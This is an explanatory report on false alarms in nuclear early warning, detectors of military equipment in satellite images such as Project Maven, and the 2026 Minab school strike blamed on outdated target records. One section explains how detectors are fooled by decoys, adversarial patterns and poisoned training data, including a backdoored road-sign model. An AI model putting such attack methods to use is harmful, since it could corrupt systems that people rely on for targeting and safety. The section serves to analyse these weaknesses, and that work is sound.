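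The likely cause was sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) calculated in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment. High clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. They call this a guess, but point out that the next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle. Both satellites detected infrared, but the clouds could not have mirrored sunlight into both at once. A second sensor that uses the same physics can therefore catch this kind of error if it watches from a suitable angle.

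People often tell the story as proof that human judgement is a reliable safeguard. Petrov's reasons were not equally good.

One reason to doubt the alarm was that Soviet radars had seen nothing. But the Soviet Union had built the satellites because they could give perhaps 30 minutes of warning, against about 15 from radar. For roughly the first quarter of an hour, the radars would have seen nothing whether or not missiles were coming. Petrov made his decision less than five minutes after the alarm began, when the lack of a radar detection was almost no evidence that the alarm was false. It became strong evidence only later, when real missiles would have risen above the horizon.

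Petrov also reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* recounts that Soviet officers had learned to expect a massive American attack. Suppose that only one American attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would look like this. The display would then be 50 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack. But if the Americans had planned to open with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command centres, one attack in three might look like this, and the display would be only 1.5 times as likely in a false alarm. Petrov could not have known American plans well enough to choose between these estimates. The same reasoning would have given the wrong answer in Colorado in 1979, when the screens showed 1,400 missiles but there was no attack.

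Petrov's distrust of the equipment was a better reason. Physics Today reports that he doubted the satellite technology, and he later complained that the authorities had rushed the system into service. An untested detector is likely to produce false alarms whatever an enemy plans. Petrov's own account of the decision was less analytical. "I had a funny feeling in my gut," he said, as quoted in Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*.

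It is not clear that Petrov prevented a war. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Korducki that the alert had gone up the chain of command automatically and that Petrov could neither order nor stop a launch. By Podvig's account, Soviet leaders would first have issued a preliminary command, then launched missiles only after direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. This makes an immediate launch on Petrov's word unlikely. Podvig also says that nobody would have launched anything, but that is less certain, because frightened leaders might not have followed the written procedure. He still credits Petrov with courage for contradicting a system the Soviet military was very proud of.

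Hart and Goldwater had asked whether the American controllers who recognised false data in 1980 could also have recognised a real attack that began with false data. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that the American alarms might have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. In each of these cases, conditions were calm enough, or the clues odd enough, for people to judge correctly.

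### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar tracked a rocket rising from the coast of northern Norway. It was a research rocket for studying the northern lights, but it resembled an American submarine-launched missile, which could have reached Moscow in roughly ten minutes. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Russia went on high alert, according to an account in the National Security Archive. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the device that connected him to his commanders, for the first time.

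The radar had correctly detected a large rocket, but people were wrong about what it might be. They tracked it for several minutes until they could see that it was heading away from Russia, and no other missiles appeared. Russia has published no records comparable to the minute-by-minute American ones of June 1980, so it is uncertain how seriously its leaders took the warning.

A satellite would have been of limited use. If it had detected the motor, it would have confirmed, correctly, that someone had launched a rocket. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) concluded that the Russian system could detect a massive attack but not reliably a single launch, so a failure to detect the motor would have meant little. Russia began launching newer satellites in 2015, but the physicist Theodore Postol, whom Shipler (2022) interviewed, still believed that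 they could not detect a missile against the ground when looking straight down. That would leave Russia without dependable confirmation by two kinds of sensor.

### The joint centre that never opened

The officers who tracked the Norwegian rocket needed outside information to identify it. In September 1998 Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton agreed to share information from their countries' warning systems. On 4 June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a memorandum to create a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would work side by side around the clock.

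Each government would have sent the centre a processed report soon after its sensors detected a launch. The report would have given the time and area of the launch, the general class of missile, its heading, and the estimated time and area of impact. The centre would have covered the two countries' own launches first and those of other states later. Neither government would have shared its raw sensor data, which might have revealed what its satellites and radars could miss.

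A smaller version of the data-sharing plan had already worked. Around New Year 2000, when both governments feared that the date change would make old computers malfunction, Russian and American officers sat together in Colorado Springs and used American data to watch for launches.

The permanent centre stalled over whether the United States should pay Russian taxes on its equipment and who would be liable for accidents or damage. Two governments that badly wanted the centre could probably have settled these disputes. Relations then worsened, partly over American plans for missile defence. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev promised in 2009 to revive the project but did not open the centre, and most military cooperation ended after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. A 1988 agreement still required each side to give advance notice of its strategic missile tests, though it did not cover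 Norwegian research rockets. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep to that agreement.

The centre would probably have helped more in 1995 than in 1983. In 1995, an American report of a single rocket flying north from Norway could have calmed Russian officers, who could have compared it with their own radar track. In 1983, an American report of no launches from Montana would have been much less convincing, because a government launching a surprise attack, which Petrov's superiors feared most, would send the same report.

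Sharing processed data could also have spread an error. If NORAD had sent reports to Moscow through the faulty equipment of June 1980, Soviet officers might have read that the United States was detecting 2,020 of their missiles. They would have known at once that the number was false, but not whether the Americans also knew.

### What governments say about AI in nuclear warning

In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In December 2024 Congress wrote into law that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out such a decision. None of these measures bars the use of AI in warning systems. General Anthony Cotton, then head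 of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help leaders make decisions but must never make them itself.

Russia did not join the Western commitment of 2022. Its nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. It lists reliable data about a missile launch against Russia among the conditions for using them, but it does not mention AI or explain what makes such data reliable. The Soviet Union had gone further towards automation than the United States. In the 1980s it developed Perimeter, a system that would let a few officers in a bunker set off a largely automatic retaliation under conditions such as nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership.

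A promise to keep a person in the loop would have changed little in June 1980, because people made every decision that night and SAC still started its engines in response to random 2s. SAC's later instruction to check the direct sensor data first was more specific, but it depended on the officer having data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. The American and Russian statements do not guarantee officers such data when an AI system is between them and the sensors.

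## Software that identifies military equipment in satellite images

Software that searches satellite photographs has a more varied job than early-warning systems, which look only for missiles in flight. A missile launcher can be green or tan, in the open or half under a net, and parked beside a lorry of the same length. Developers could not write rules for every case, so they train the software on labelled examples.

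The objects are also tiny. In *Transforming Terrain*, a public interview by the Council on Foreign Relations, NGA's then director, Frank Whitworth, compared the agency's task with that of the cameras that check faces at airports. A traveller's face fills about 80% of the picture, while the objects NGA looks for fill about 0.00002%. A vehicle of 20 square metres would take up that share of a scene ten kilometres on each side. Whitworth gave The Cipher Brief a figure for the objects that was a thousand times larger, and he told the Council that he was deliberately blurring the numbers.

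### Examples, scores and thresholds

In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (2017), Marcum, Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri describe each step of building a detector for the sites from which air-defence crews fire at aircraft. A typical site has four to six launch pads in a ring, with roads between them.

The team started with pictures of 94 sites in China. For each one, it added four pictures of ground five kilometres away as examples of places without a site. It then mirrored, rotated and shifted the pictures and made black-and-white copies, which increased the number of site pictures from 94 to 893,376. The copies helped the software recognise a site whichever way it faced, but could not prepare it for a kind of site missing from the original 94.

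The detector is a neural network, a program that uses millions of adjustable numbers called weights to turn the pixels of a picture into a score between 0 and 1. During training, the computer compares each score with a person's label for the picture and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, pictures of sites mostly score near 1 and other pictures near 0. The team saved effort by starting with a network whose weights had already been trained on 1.2 million everyday photographs.

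Someone must then choose a threshold, the score above which the software reports a site. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed detections. The Missouri network found 96.7% of the sites the team had held back from training with the threshold at 0.5, and 94.5% with it at 0.99. The team chose 0.99 because it expected the lower setting to produce too many false alarms for people to check.

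The best threshold depends on what officials will do with the reports. A planner routing aircraft around air defences may accept many false alarms to avoid missing one site, but an officer choosing targets has more reason to fear them. No practical threshold, however, will remove a harmless object that the network scores at 0.999.

A detector usually becomes less accurate when new images differ from its training images. Snow can cover the tracks and edges that the detector relies on, radar images look unlike photographs, and an army can introduce a launcher with a new shape. But some differences matter little. When Marcum and colleagues tested their networks on black-and-white versions of colour images, the three largest lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy. Their software also found a site whose pads formed a semicircle, a layout that no other Chinese site in their collection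 had.

The team trained another network on about 2,200 sites from around the world. It was 96.6% accurate, while the network trained only on Chinese sites was 98.2% accurate. The researchers concluded that a model for one country can be more accurate than a general one. They may be right, but they tested the first network on sites worldwide and the second only on Chinese sites, so the gap may exist only because Chinese sites look more alike.

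NGA keeps separate models for different situations, as Whitworth explained in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) also described a system that lets troops train a new model in the field within hours or days instead of months. The troops would still need labelled pictures of the new equipment or terrain, which may be scarce when a war begins.

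### A search for sixteen missile sites

The Missouri team tried its detector on about 94,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China, along the coast facing Taiwan. The area held 16 missile sites. A public list included 14 of them, and three students found the other two while searching the images by eye.

The software examined 19.7 million overlapping squares of ground, each 256 metres wide. It flagged 9,278 of them, fewer than one in 2,000, and merged neighbouring flags into 2,079 candidate locations. Only 15 of these were real sites. The network had done well on its tests, but more than 99% of the candidates were false alarms because missile sites are very rare.

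People then had to sort the candidates. Marcum and colleagues compared groups of searchers using the F1 score, a single figure equal to 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

| Searchers | Method | Average time | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three students with about 700 hours' experience of image analysis | Searched all the images by eye | 60 hours | 90.0% |
| Four novices | Checked the software's candidates | 42 minutes | 89.9% |
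| Two people with at least 1,000 hours' experience | Checked the software's candidates | 43 minutes | 96.8% |

The novices were about as accurate as the more experienced students, and the team calculated that they searched the same area 81 times faster. That figure counts only human time and leaves out the additional 13 hours or so that the computers needed to score the images. The result for the most experienced pair is weaker evidence, because one of them co-wrote the paper and had prepared the other searchers' instructions.

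The software also discarded a real site. The network gave the site a score of 0.99999, but the merging step treated the detection as a stray because no neighbouring square passed the threshold. None of the six people who relied on the software could find the site, because it was not on their list, but all three students who searched by eye found it.

Some of the same researchers searched the area again with a newer network, which produced 354 candidates, including all 16 sites (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020, *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*). They then trained more detectors to find launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles around each candidate, and combined the results in various ways. The last rows of this table show two of these combinations.

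| Method | Real sites found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 network | 15 | 2,064 | 0.7% |
| 2020 network alone | 16 | 338 | 4.5% |
| 2020 network with parts, keeping every site | 16 | 39 | 29% |
| 2020 network with parts, best F1 score | 15 | 11 | 58% |

The last method produces 28 fewer false alarms than the one above it but misses one more real site. Whether that makes it the better choice depends on what a missed air-defence site could do.

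The improvement is large, but the best figures are probably optimistic because the researchers tried more than 200 combinations and reported the ones that did best on these 16 sites. Those combinations might do worse elsewhere. The extra detectors also don't provide independent corroboration, since they examine the same kind of image of the same place and a dummy site with dummy launchers could fool all of them.

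The 2020 network was 99.4% accurate in ordinary tests, but only 4.5% of its detections in the search were correct. Cannaday and colleagues calculate that a 99% accurate detector would make 88,000 errors while scanning 10,000 square kilometres in small overlapping squares. They warn that so many errors would tire analysts and turn them against the software.

The software can support a claim that a missile site exists, but not that its missiles are there today. Marcum and colleagues found that one image often could not show whether a site was active, because crews move launchers between sites or keep them in nearby buildings.

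The Missouri researchers used commercial images and published their method and the locations of the sites, so another government could repeat the search. This is an advantage over secret systems, and it matters for proposals to monitor treaties with satellites.

### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon approved Project Maven in April 2017 to analyse drone video, which it was collecting faster than people could watch. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a history of the project by the journalist Katrina Manson. Special operations troops in Somalia received the first models in 2017 and disconnected them after finding them useless.

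Maven's algorithms later proved useful in some cases. During a live raid, one picked out a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections at that stage were wrong. A detector that is wrong this often can still help people who have time to check its reports, but it would be dangerous to fire on its detections without checking them.

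In 2020 Maven's developers began training models on satellite photographs, partly because satellites are harder than drones to shoot down or jam. NGA took over the image-analysis work in 2023.

The name Maven now covers both NGA Maven, a set of models that find and classify objects in images and video, and the Maven Smart System, a platform on which officers see those detections alongside other information. The software company Palantir developed the platform. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon's data and AI office ran it in 2025.

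The platform lets an officer view a suspected launcher alongside other intelligence about the area and the aircraft and munitions available to attack the launcher. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that more than 179 data feeds went into the system.

Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that he wanted several overlapping sources before making a positive identification, NGA's term for confidently telling an enemy object from anything else. The feeds help only where they independently corroborate one another, and a full screen may look convincing even if everything on it comes from one photograph.

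People still confirm the software's findings and decide whether to attack. In a 2020 exercise in North Carolina, a program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). Soldiers confirmed the target, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The exercise showed that a detection could pass quickly from an image to a weapon, but because there was only one known target, it could show little about how often the detections were correct.

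Two years later the same army formation, the 18th Airborne Corps, was using Maven to help Ukraine. The corps gave Ukrainian forces the locations of possible Russian targets, about 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day. Kraus also cites reports that Maven supported American forces in the 2026 war with Iran, during which a strike hit a school in Minab.

According to Manson, the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, programs that read and write text, and 5,000 afterwards. She thinks the speed is reducing people's ability to cross-check. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm repeatedly in quick succession.

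Army leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions in an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss, according to Whitworth. If 20 people shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That is long enough to look at an image again, but probably not to order a new one or call someone who knows the area.

### The missing accuracy figures

Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that people in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks about 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time. Maven's figure fell below 30% in snow.

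If these numbers measure recall, Maven missed more than two-thirds of tanks in snow. But they do not show its precision, which an officer looking at a reported tank also needs to know. Whatever the numbers measure, the drop in snow is large enough to matter, so an average over all conditions is of little use to someone fighting in winter.

The figures are also more than two years old. Developers have since had time to add training images and improve the models, so 60% is a poor estimate of what Maven can do now. No comparable public figures for 2025 or 2026 seem to exist. NGA gives no percentage and describes no test to support its claim that its models match or exceed human accuracy.

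Whitworth's public figures are mostly about speed. He said in 2025 that Maven's latency, the delay before a model delivers its detections, had improved by 80% in a year. He told The Cipher Brief that the best measure of a year's progress was how quickly the models were running. Speed is a reasonable goal for an agency with more images than it can examine, but a faster model can also deliver wrong detections sooner.

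### NGA's case for automation

NGA expects the amount of data it receives to nearly triple over five to ten years as governments and companies launch more satellites. By May 2025 its models were making millions of detections a day, far more than its analysts could review individually. Maven had 20,000 active users, more than four times as many as in March 2024.

NGA produced 7,500 maps of Latin America in about eight weeks, and Whitworth estimated that its previous methods would have taken seven and a half years. He also said that a team of 20 using Maven had matched the efficiency of the targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. He did not claim that the smaller team chose its targets more accurately.

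The time that software saves can improve accuracy if an agency uses it to repeat searches. Someone who can search a region in 42 minutes instead of 60 hours can search it again the next day, as long as new pictures arrive. Repeated searches might reveal that a launcher has moved, or that a supposed launcher has not moved for a year. But the agency could instead use the time to cover more ground with the same brief check, or it could reduce its staff.

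NGA now buys detections as well as producing its own. Taylor (2025), in *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar*, reported that the satellite company Maxar would supply automated detections of aircraft, ships, vehicles and railcars within hours of collecting the images. Maxar planned to use its own satellites and those of a second company, a third company's software platform, and a fourth company's help in validating the models. A provenance record for one of these detections would have to cover the work of all four companies.

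### "No human hands": the label and the accreditation of models

Because there were more detections than analysts could review, NGA began sending out some products that no person had handled, labeled "machine-generated GEOINT". Software also writes each label, using information about that product.

The label's distinction between interpreting an image and distributing the product is useful. The reader should worry mainly about human error if a person interpreted the photograph and software only sent out the result, but if software interpreted it, the reader should ask how well the model performs on that kind of object and terrain.

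The label may not answer that question. NGA would not publish an example or the full wording, and the public descriptions do not mention the model's false-alarm rate, the threshold, how closely the image resembles the training images, or any second source. A reader who learns only that a machine made the product may distrust a very reliable detection of an airliner and accept a doubtful detection of a launcher under trees.

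The phrase "no human hands" also applies only to the last stage. People labelled the training images and chose which objects the model should look for, and their mistakes can affect every product the model makes.

NGA checks the models themselves through an accreditation programme, which Whitworth announced as a pilot at a Defense Writers Group briefing (2024). He defined accreditation as an evaluation of how a programme develops and tests its models. He expected NGA and its partners to use an accredited model when they attached a formal level of certainty to an identification. By May 2025 NGA had accredited two models, one of which Maven used. It had also set criteria for a model card, a standard document that normally describes a model's purpose, training and test results.

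Accreditation can catch bad practices, such as testing a model on images it saw in training, but it cannot establish that a particular detection is correct. Even a careful test in summer would not show how the model performs in snow unless the developers included snowy images. Two models is also a small number for an agency that was using many.

Accreditation does little to persuade the state being assessed, which cannot inspect the model card. The label might even make that state more suspicious, because it would learn that no American analyst had examined the image before officials acted on it.

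### Decoys, camouflage and attacks on the model

The Missouri researchers did not test their detectors against attempts to fool them. An army that expects satellites overhead will try to cause false alarms, missed detections or both.

Decoys cause false alarms. The best of the Missouri methods reported 15 real sites and 11 false ones, a precision of 58%. If China had built 30 convincing dummy sites in the area, the method would have reported 41 false sites, and its precision would have fallen to 27%. Better training might not help much, because a good dummy has the features that the network is supposed to find.

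Evidence from the field suggests that decoys work. In 2022 Ukrainian officials told *The Washington Post* that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at wooden copies of American rocket launchers. Ukraine had an interest in advertising this success. The account also concerns Russian drones and their operators, so it does not show how often a decoy fools a classifier in satellite images.

Camouflage causes missed detections by covering an object or breaking up its outline. In 2023, Russian crews laid car tyres on the wings of bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the following year that many image-recognition models had trouble identifying an aircraft with tyres on its wings. A person looking at the same image would probably still see a bomber. Moore gave no error rates, though, and the tyres may have had other purposes, such as protection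 from drones.

An attacker can also design a pattern for a particular model. Training a network involves calculating how to change its weights so that its scores become more accurate. The attacker uses much the same calculation to change the picture instead of the weights, so that the score for an aircraft or a tank falls. The resulting pattern may look to a person like a meaningless patch of colours.

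Such patterns have worked in experiments. In a study presented in 2022, Andrew Du and colleagues put printed patterns on and around cars, filmed them from above and found that a detector became much worse at spotting the cars. Fooling a detector is harder in satellite images, because the fine details of a pattern blur together. A truck six metres long and three metres wide covers about 200 pixels in an image with 30-centimetre pixels, and only 18 in one with one-metre pixels. The pattern must also work despite dirt, shadows and changes in viewing angle.

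The attacker probably doesn't have the secret model, but it can build a similar one and find a pattern that fools it. The same pattern sometimes fools the secret model too. NGA's use of many models may offer some protection, but less if developers trained them on the same pictures.

Corrupted training data, by contrast, builds the weakness into the model before anyone uses it. In 2017, New York University researchers Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg added mislabelled pictures to the training set of a model that read road signs. The model worked normally on other signs but classified a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. Someone with access to an agency's labels could similarly try to make its model misidentify any launcher with a particular mark on its roof.

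An adversary could also corrupt the training data without breaking into any computer. It could leave dummy launchers in the open for years, so that analysts label them as real and developers train on the images. If hurried reviewers accept a decoy and the agency uses their decisions as labels, the next model may become more confident that decoys of that kind are real.

Whitworth acknowledged in 2024 that clever adversaries would try to confound training data. He trusted analysts with 10 to 40 years' experience to notice this quickly and correct the model. They are probably the best people to do it, but he also described data labelling as an additional burden on their time. NGA's plan to spend more than $700 million on outside labelling would ease that burden, but it would also mean that many more people could introduce or hide errors.

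There appears to be no well-documented public case of a specially designed pattern or corrupted training data misleading a military detector in the field. Such attacks may have gone unreported, since the victim might not notice them and neither side would have much reason to publish the details. Ordinary decoys and camouflage have been used for much longer, and they require no knowledge of the software.

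A different kind of sensor can expose many of these tricks. A painted wooden launcher may look real in a photograph but give a weak radar echo and no engine heat. Its builders can add metal reflectors and a heater, but each raises the decoy's cost. The army that built it has reason not to correct a false report, so an analyst should not take its silence as confirmation.

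## The strike on the Minab school in February 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, a school day and the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school operated openly, with a website, brightly painted walls and its own entrance, but American records still listed the building as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces.

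The school building had once been part of an IRGC base. Software later stored that outdated description and showed it to the officers choosing targets, so the mistaken label was not a machine-generated assessment in the strict sense. Most public information about the error comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN, because the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November 2026.

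### How the school stayed on the target list

In 2013 the school building and the adjacent naval base formed a single compound. Straight Arrow News reported that satellite images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation, which ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), describes a 2018 image showing a soccer pitch, rows for assembly and play markings on the ground.

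In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and wrote a remark about them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the remark never reached commanders. Bloomberg first reported this in June, in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*. Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, and none of them updated the database either. It is not clear what they were looking for. Someone counting patrol boats at the base in an image may pay little attention to the building next door.

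Once President Trump had decided on war, analysts had to quickly update their information on thousands of Iranian sites. According to a CNN report of 7 July, which the Greek news site Sofokleous10 recounts at length in *CNN* (2026), they began with "upper-tier" targets, mostly mobile weapons and the sites that most threatened American forces, and largely finished those. Fixed sites generally ranked lower because they do not move, so many of their records were still out of date when the war began. This was a sensible way to keep coordinates accurate, but fixed buildings can still change hands, as the one in Minab had.

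The first missiles hit the area at about 10:45 on a Saturday morning, the start of the Iranian working week. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* counts at least six precise strikes inside the naval compound and a seventh on the school. Bloomberg's sources say two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the school building was itself on the American target list, so these do not seem to have been stray shots at the base.

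Accounts of the label differ slightly. According to Newser's summary, people familiar with the operation told the Post that the building was listed as a factory and that someone may have confused it with a nearby arms depot. Bloomberg's sources describe an IRGC facility. Both accounts could be right if one entry recorded the building's type and another recorded its owner.

### MIDB, MARS and the age of a record

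The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB, which dates from the 1980s. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is responsible for it, and analysts enter much of the data by hand. It covers foreign forces and installations worldwide and holds the target lists and the "no-strike" lists of places that American forces must not attack. Each potential target has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and a particular agency or command has to keep the intelligence under that number current. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, called MIDB "unable to meet current needs".

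The Pentagon plans to replace MIDB with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, or MARS, which uses AI and needs less manual work. MARS entered operational use in early 2026, but the full changeover is years late. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source.

A record in either database shows that somebody once judged a site to be, for example, a naval facility. An officer cannot tell from that label alone whether the judgement is a week or thirteen years old. The date of last verification shows when somebody last checked the judgement against fresh evidence.

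Even the date can mislead, because a record may have several. If a clerk copies an entry from 2013 into a new system in 2026, the copy may get a 2026 date although nobody has looked at the site again. A reviewer who opens a record for an unrelated reason may also leave a recent date that looks like a verification.

Public accounts differ on the age of the targeting information used at Minab. According to The New York Times, targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery. CNN's sources said the information on many targets, including the IRGC facility beside the school, was more than ten years old. Both could be true if the site's label was older than the image. In that case, the image would date from about 2019, when the fence, separate entrance and playground were already there. A newer image might not have prevented the strike on the school unless someone had also checked whether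 the old label was still correct.

### How many people died

Published death tolls range from about 150 to more than 180. In the first days, Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died. Stewart and Ali could not confirm that figure in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Iranian authorities told The New York Times the strike had killed at least 175 people. The American broadcaster NPR reported at least 165 civilian deaths in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026).

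The most detailed count comes from the general prosecutor in Minab, who put the final toll at 156 in early April (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). He listed 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 female teachers, the unborn child of one of the teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Amnesty International also gives 156 dead, including 120 children.

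Iranian state media gave a higher figure of 168 children and 14 teachers. President Masoud Pezeshkian repeated the figure of 168 children in November, according to Al-Ahed News' *Pezeshkian Vows Iran Will Never Forget Minab School Attack*. But that same month the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV put the total dead at 168, including 123 children, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). The figure of 168 children may be a total death toll misreported as a count of children. Bloomberg's own figure in September was more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

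Almost all these numbers depend on Iranian sources, and the US government has confirmed none of them. Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, raised this objection in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). Human Rights Watch could immediately match some of the reported names with details on body bags and caskets. This supports part of the list but does not establish the total. The prosecutor's figure is probably the best of the official Iranian ones, because outsiders could check it group by group.

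### Disregarded alerts or misplaced reliance on Maven

CNN's sources blame senior commanders. Both databases showed that the information on Iranian targets needed updating before anyone used it. The target-development system also carried alerts, and a senior officer had to approve any site with such an alert before it could go on the strike list. Three people told CNN that commanders set the alerts aside and approved some strikes, including the one that hit the school. "It was obviously old info," one of them said, as quoted by Aydogan (2026) for the Turkish news agency Anadolu. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for expediency.

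Even a careful officer might override an alert that the data on a site is old. Suppose a strike list contains 1,000 fixed sites, five of which have become schools or clinics. All five carry the alert, but so do 495 sites that are still military. An officer who overrides any one alert has a 99% chance of being right, but overriding all 500 means approving attacks on five civilian buildings. Because the alert appears on half the list, it also gives staff little help in deciding which sites to check first.

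Bloomberg's September report in the Los Angeles Times focuses more on the staff who prepared the targets. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said some people at Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, relied too much on the AI in the Maven Smart System. Some expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, though the officials did not know why.

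Maven's developer, Palantir, says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that users of such tools often come to expect things that the contract does not cover.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The commanders who approved the list could have seen alerts and overridden them, while staff working in Maven assumed that a record without a warning there was sound. Nobody has reported whether Maven displayed the databases' alerts. If it did, the staff had the warning they were waiting for, and if it did not, they could have taken the lack of one as a sign that somebody had checked the data. The answer matters a great deal for fixing the problem, and the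 Pentagon could provide it by publishing the Maven screens that the staff saw.

No public evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school on its own. Bloomberg reports that the site went into Maven with the wrong classification and later "emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets", which leaves open whether a person or the software recommended it. Even a perfect ranking program would have ranked the building as a naval facility, because the data listed it as one. Former officials quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) say the AI systems in the war largely performed as programmed.

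All these people have reasons to tell the story as they do. Palantir wants to protect its business, and officials who speak anonymously about an inquiry may want another office to be blamed. But the accounts agree that the information was old and that evidence of the school existed somewhere in the American system.

### The unpublished inquiry

The US military knew early that it had probably made a mistake. According to Bloomberg's sources, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American forces were responsible. Centcom opened a formal investigation in March under a general from outside the command. He submitted his report in April, and Centcom kept it.

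The DIA would normally also have examined all the satellite images and other intelligence on the strike, in the third stage of what the military calls battle damage assessment. Nobody had ordered this stage by early July, according to three sources quoted by Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. A US official, however, told CNN that the independent investigation replaced the third stage, and that Centcom needed more time because the failures went back years. That is a fair reason for a long inquiry, but it does not explain why Centcom restricted the interview findings to a handful of officers while it was still launching strikes from the same databases.

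The DIA also had reason to be cautious. A year earlier, its third-stage review of American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted President Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's capabilities. The agency's director later lost his job. An agency that expects punishment for an unwelcome finding is less likely to volunteer the next one, and users of its database will learn less about the database's errors.

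In September a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and committed a war crime. It found that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, had told Congress that the school stood on an active IRGC missile base, according to *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. Ownership of the land does not determine what the building was for, and its use as a school was visible in satellite images by 2018.

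The United States has issued no official findings since then. In October Bloomberg reported that Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes a House bill that would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the report to send it to the Armed Services Committee. The Pentagon could avoid that deadline for as long as it says the investigation is ongoing. By 22 November it had not officially stated the cause, according to an Atlantic report relayed by the Russian site 72news in *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

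The silence also affects what Iran can believe. The Iranian government knew the building was a school, but not whether American officers had made an honest mistake or had not cared. Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame, and in July he said, without offering evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be "AI generated". After that, Iran had little reason to accept the explanation that the strike was based on old data, even though it is probably true. Iran has since started legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries.

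### A thousand targets in a day

American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor. At that scale, even a very accurate database can lead to disastrous strikes. If 99.9% of the records behind 13,000 strikes were correct, 13 would still be wrong.

Officers had less time to catch wrong targets on the list. In earlier conflicts, staff spent hours preparing a list of proposed targets and working out how each fitted the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. This need not have made the list worse, because commanders could have used the time saved to check old records. The people who described the preparations say senior leaders pressed for more targets instead.

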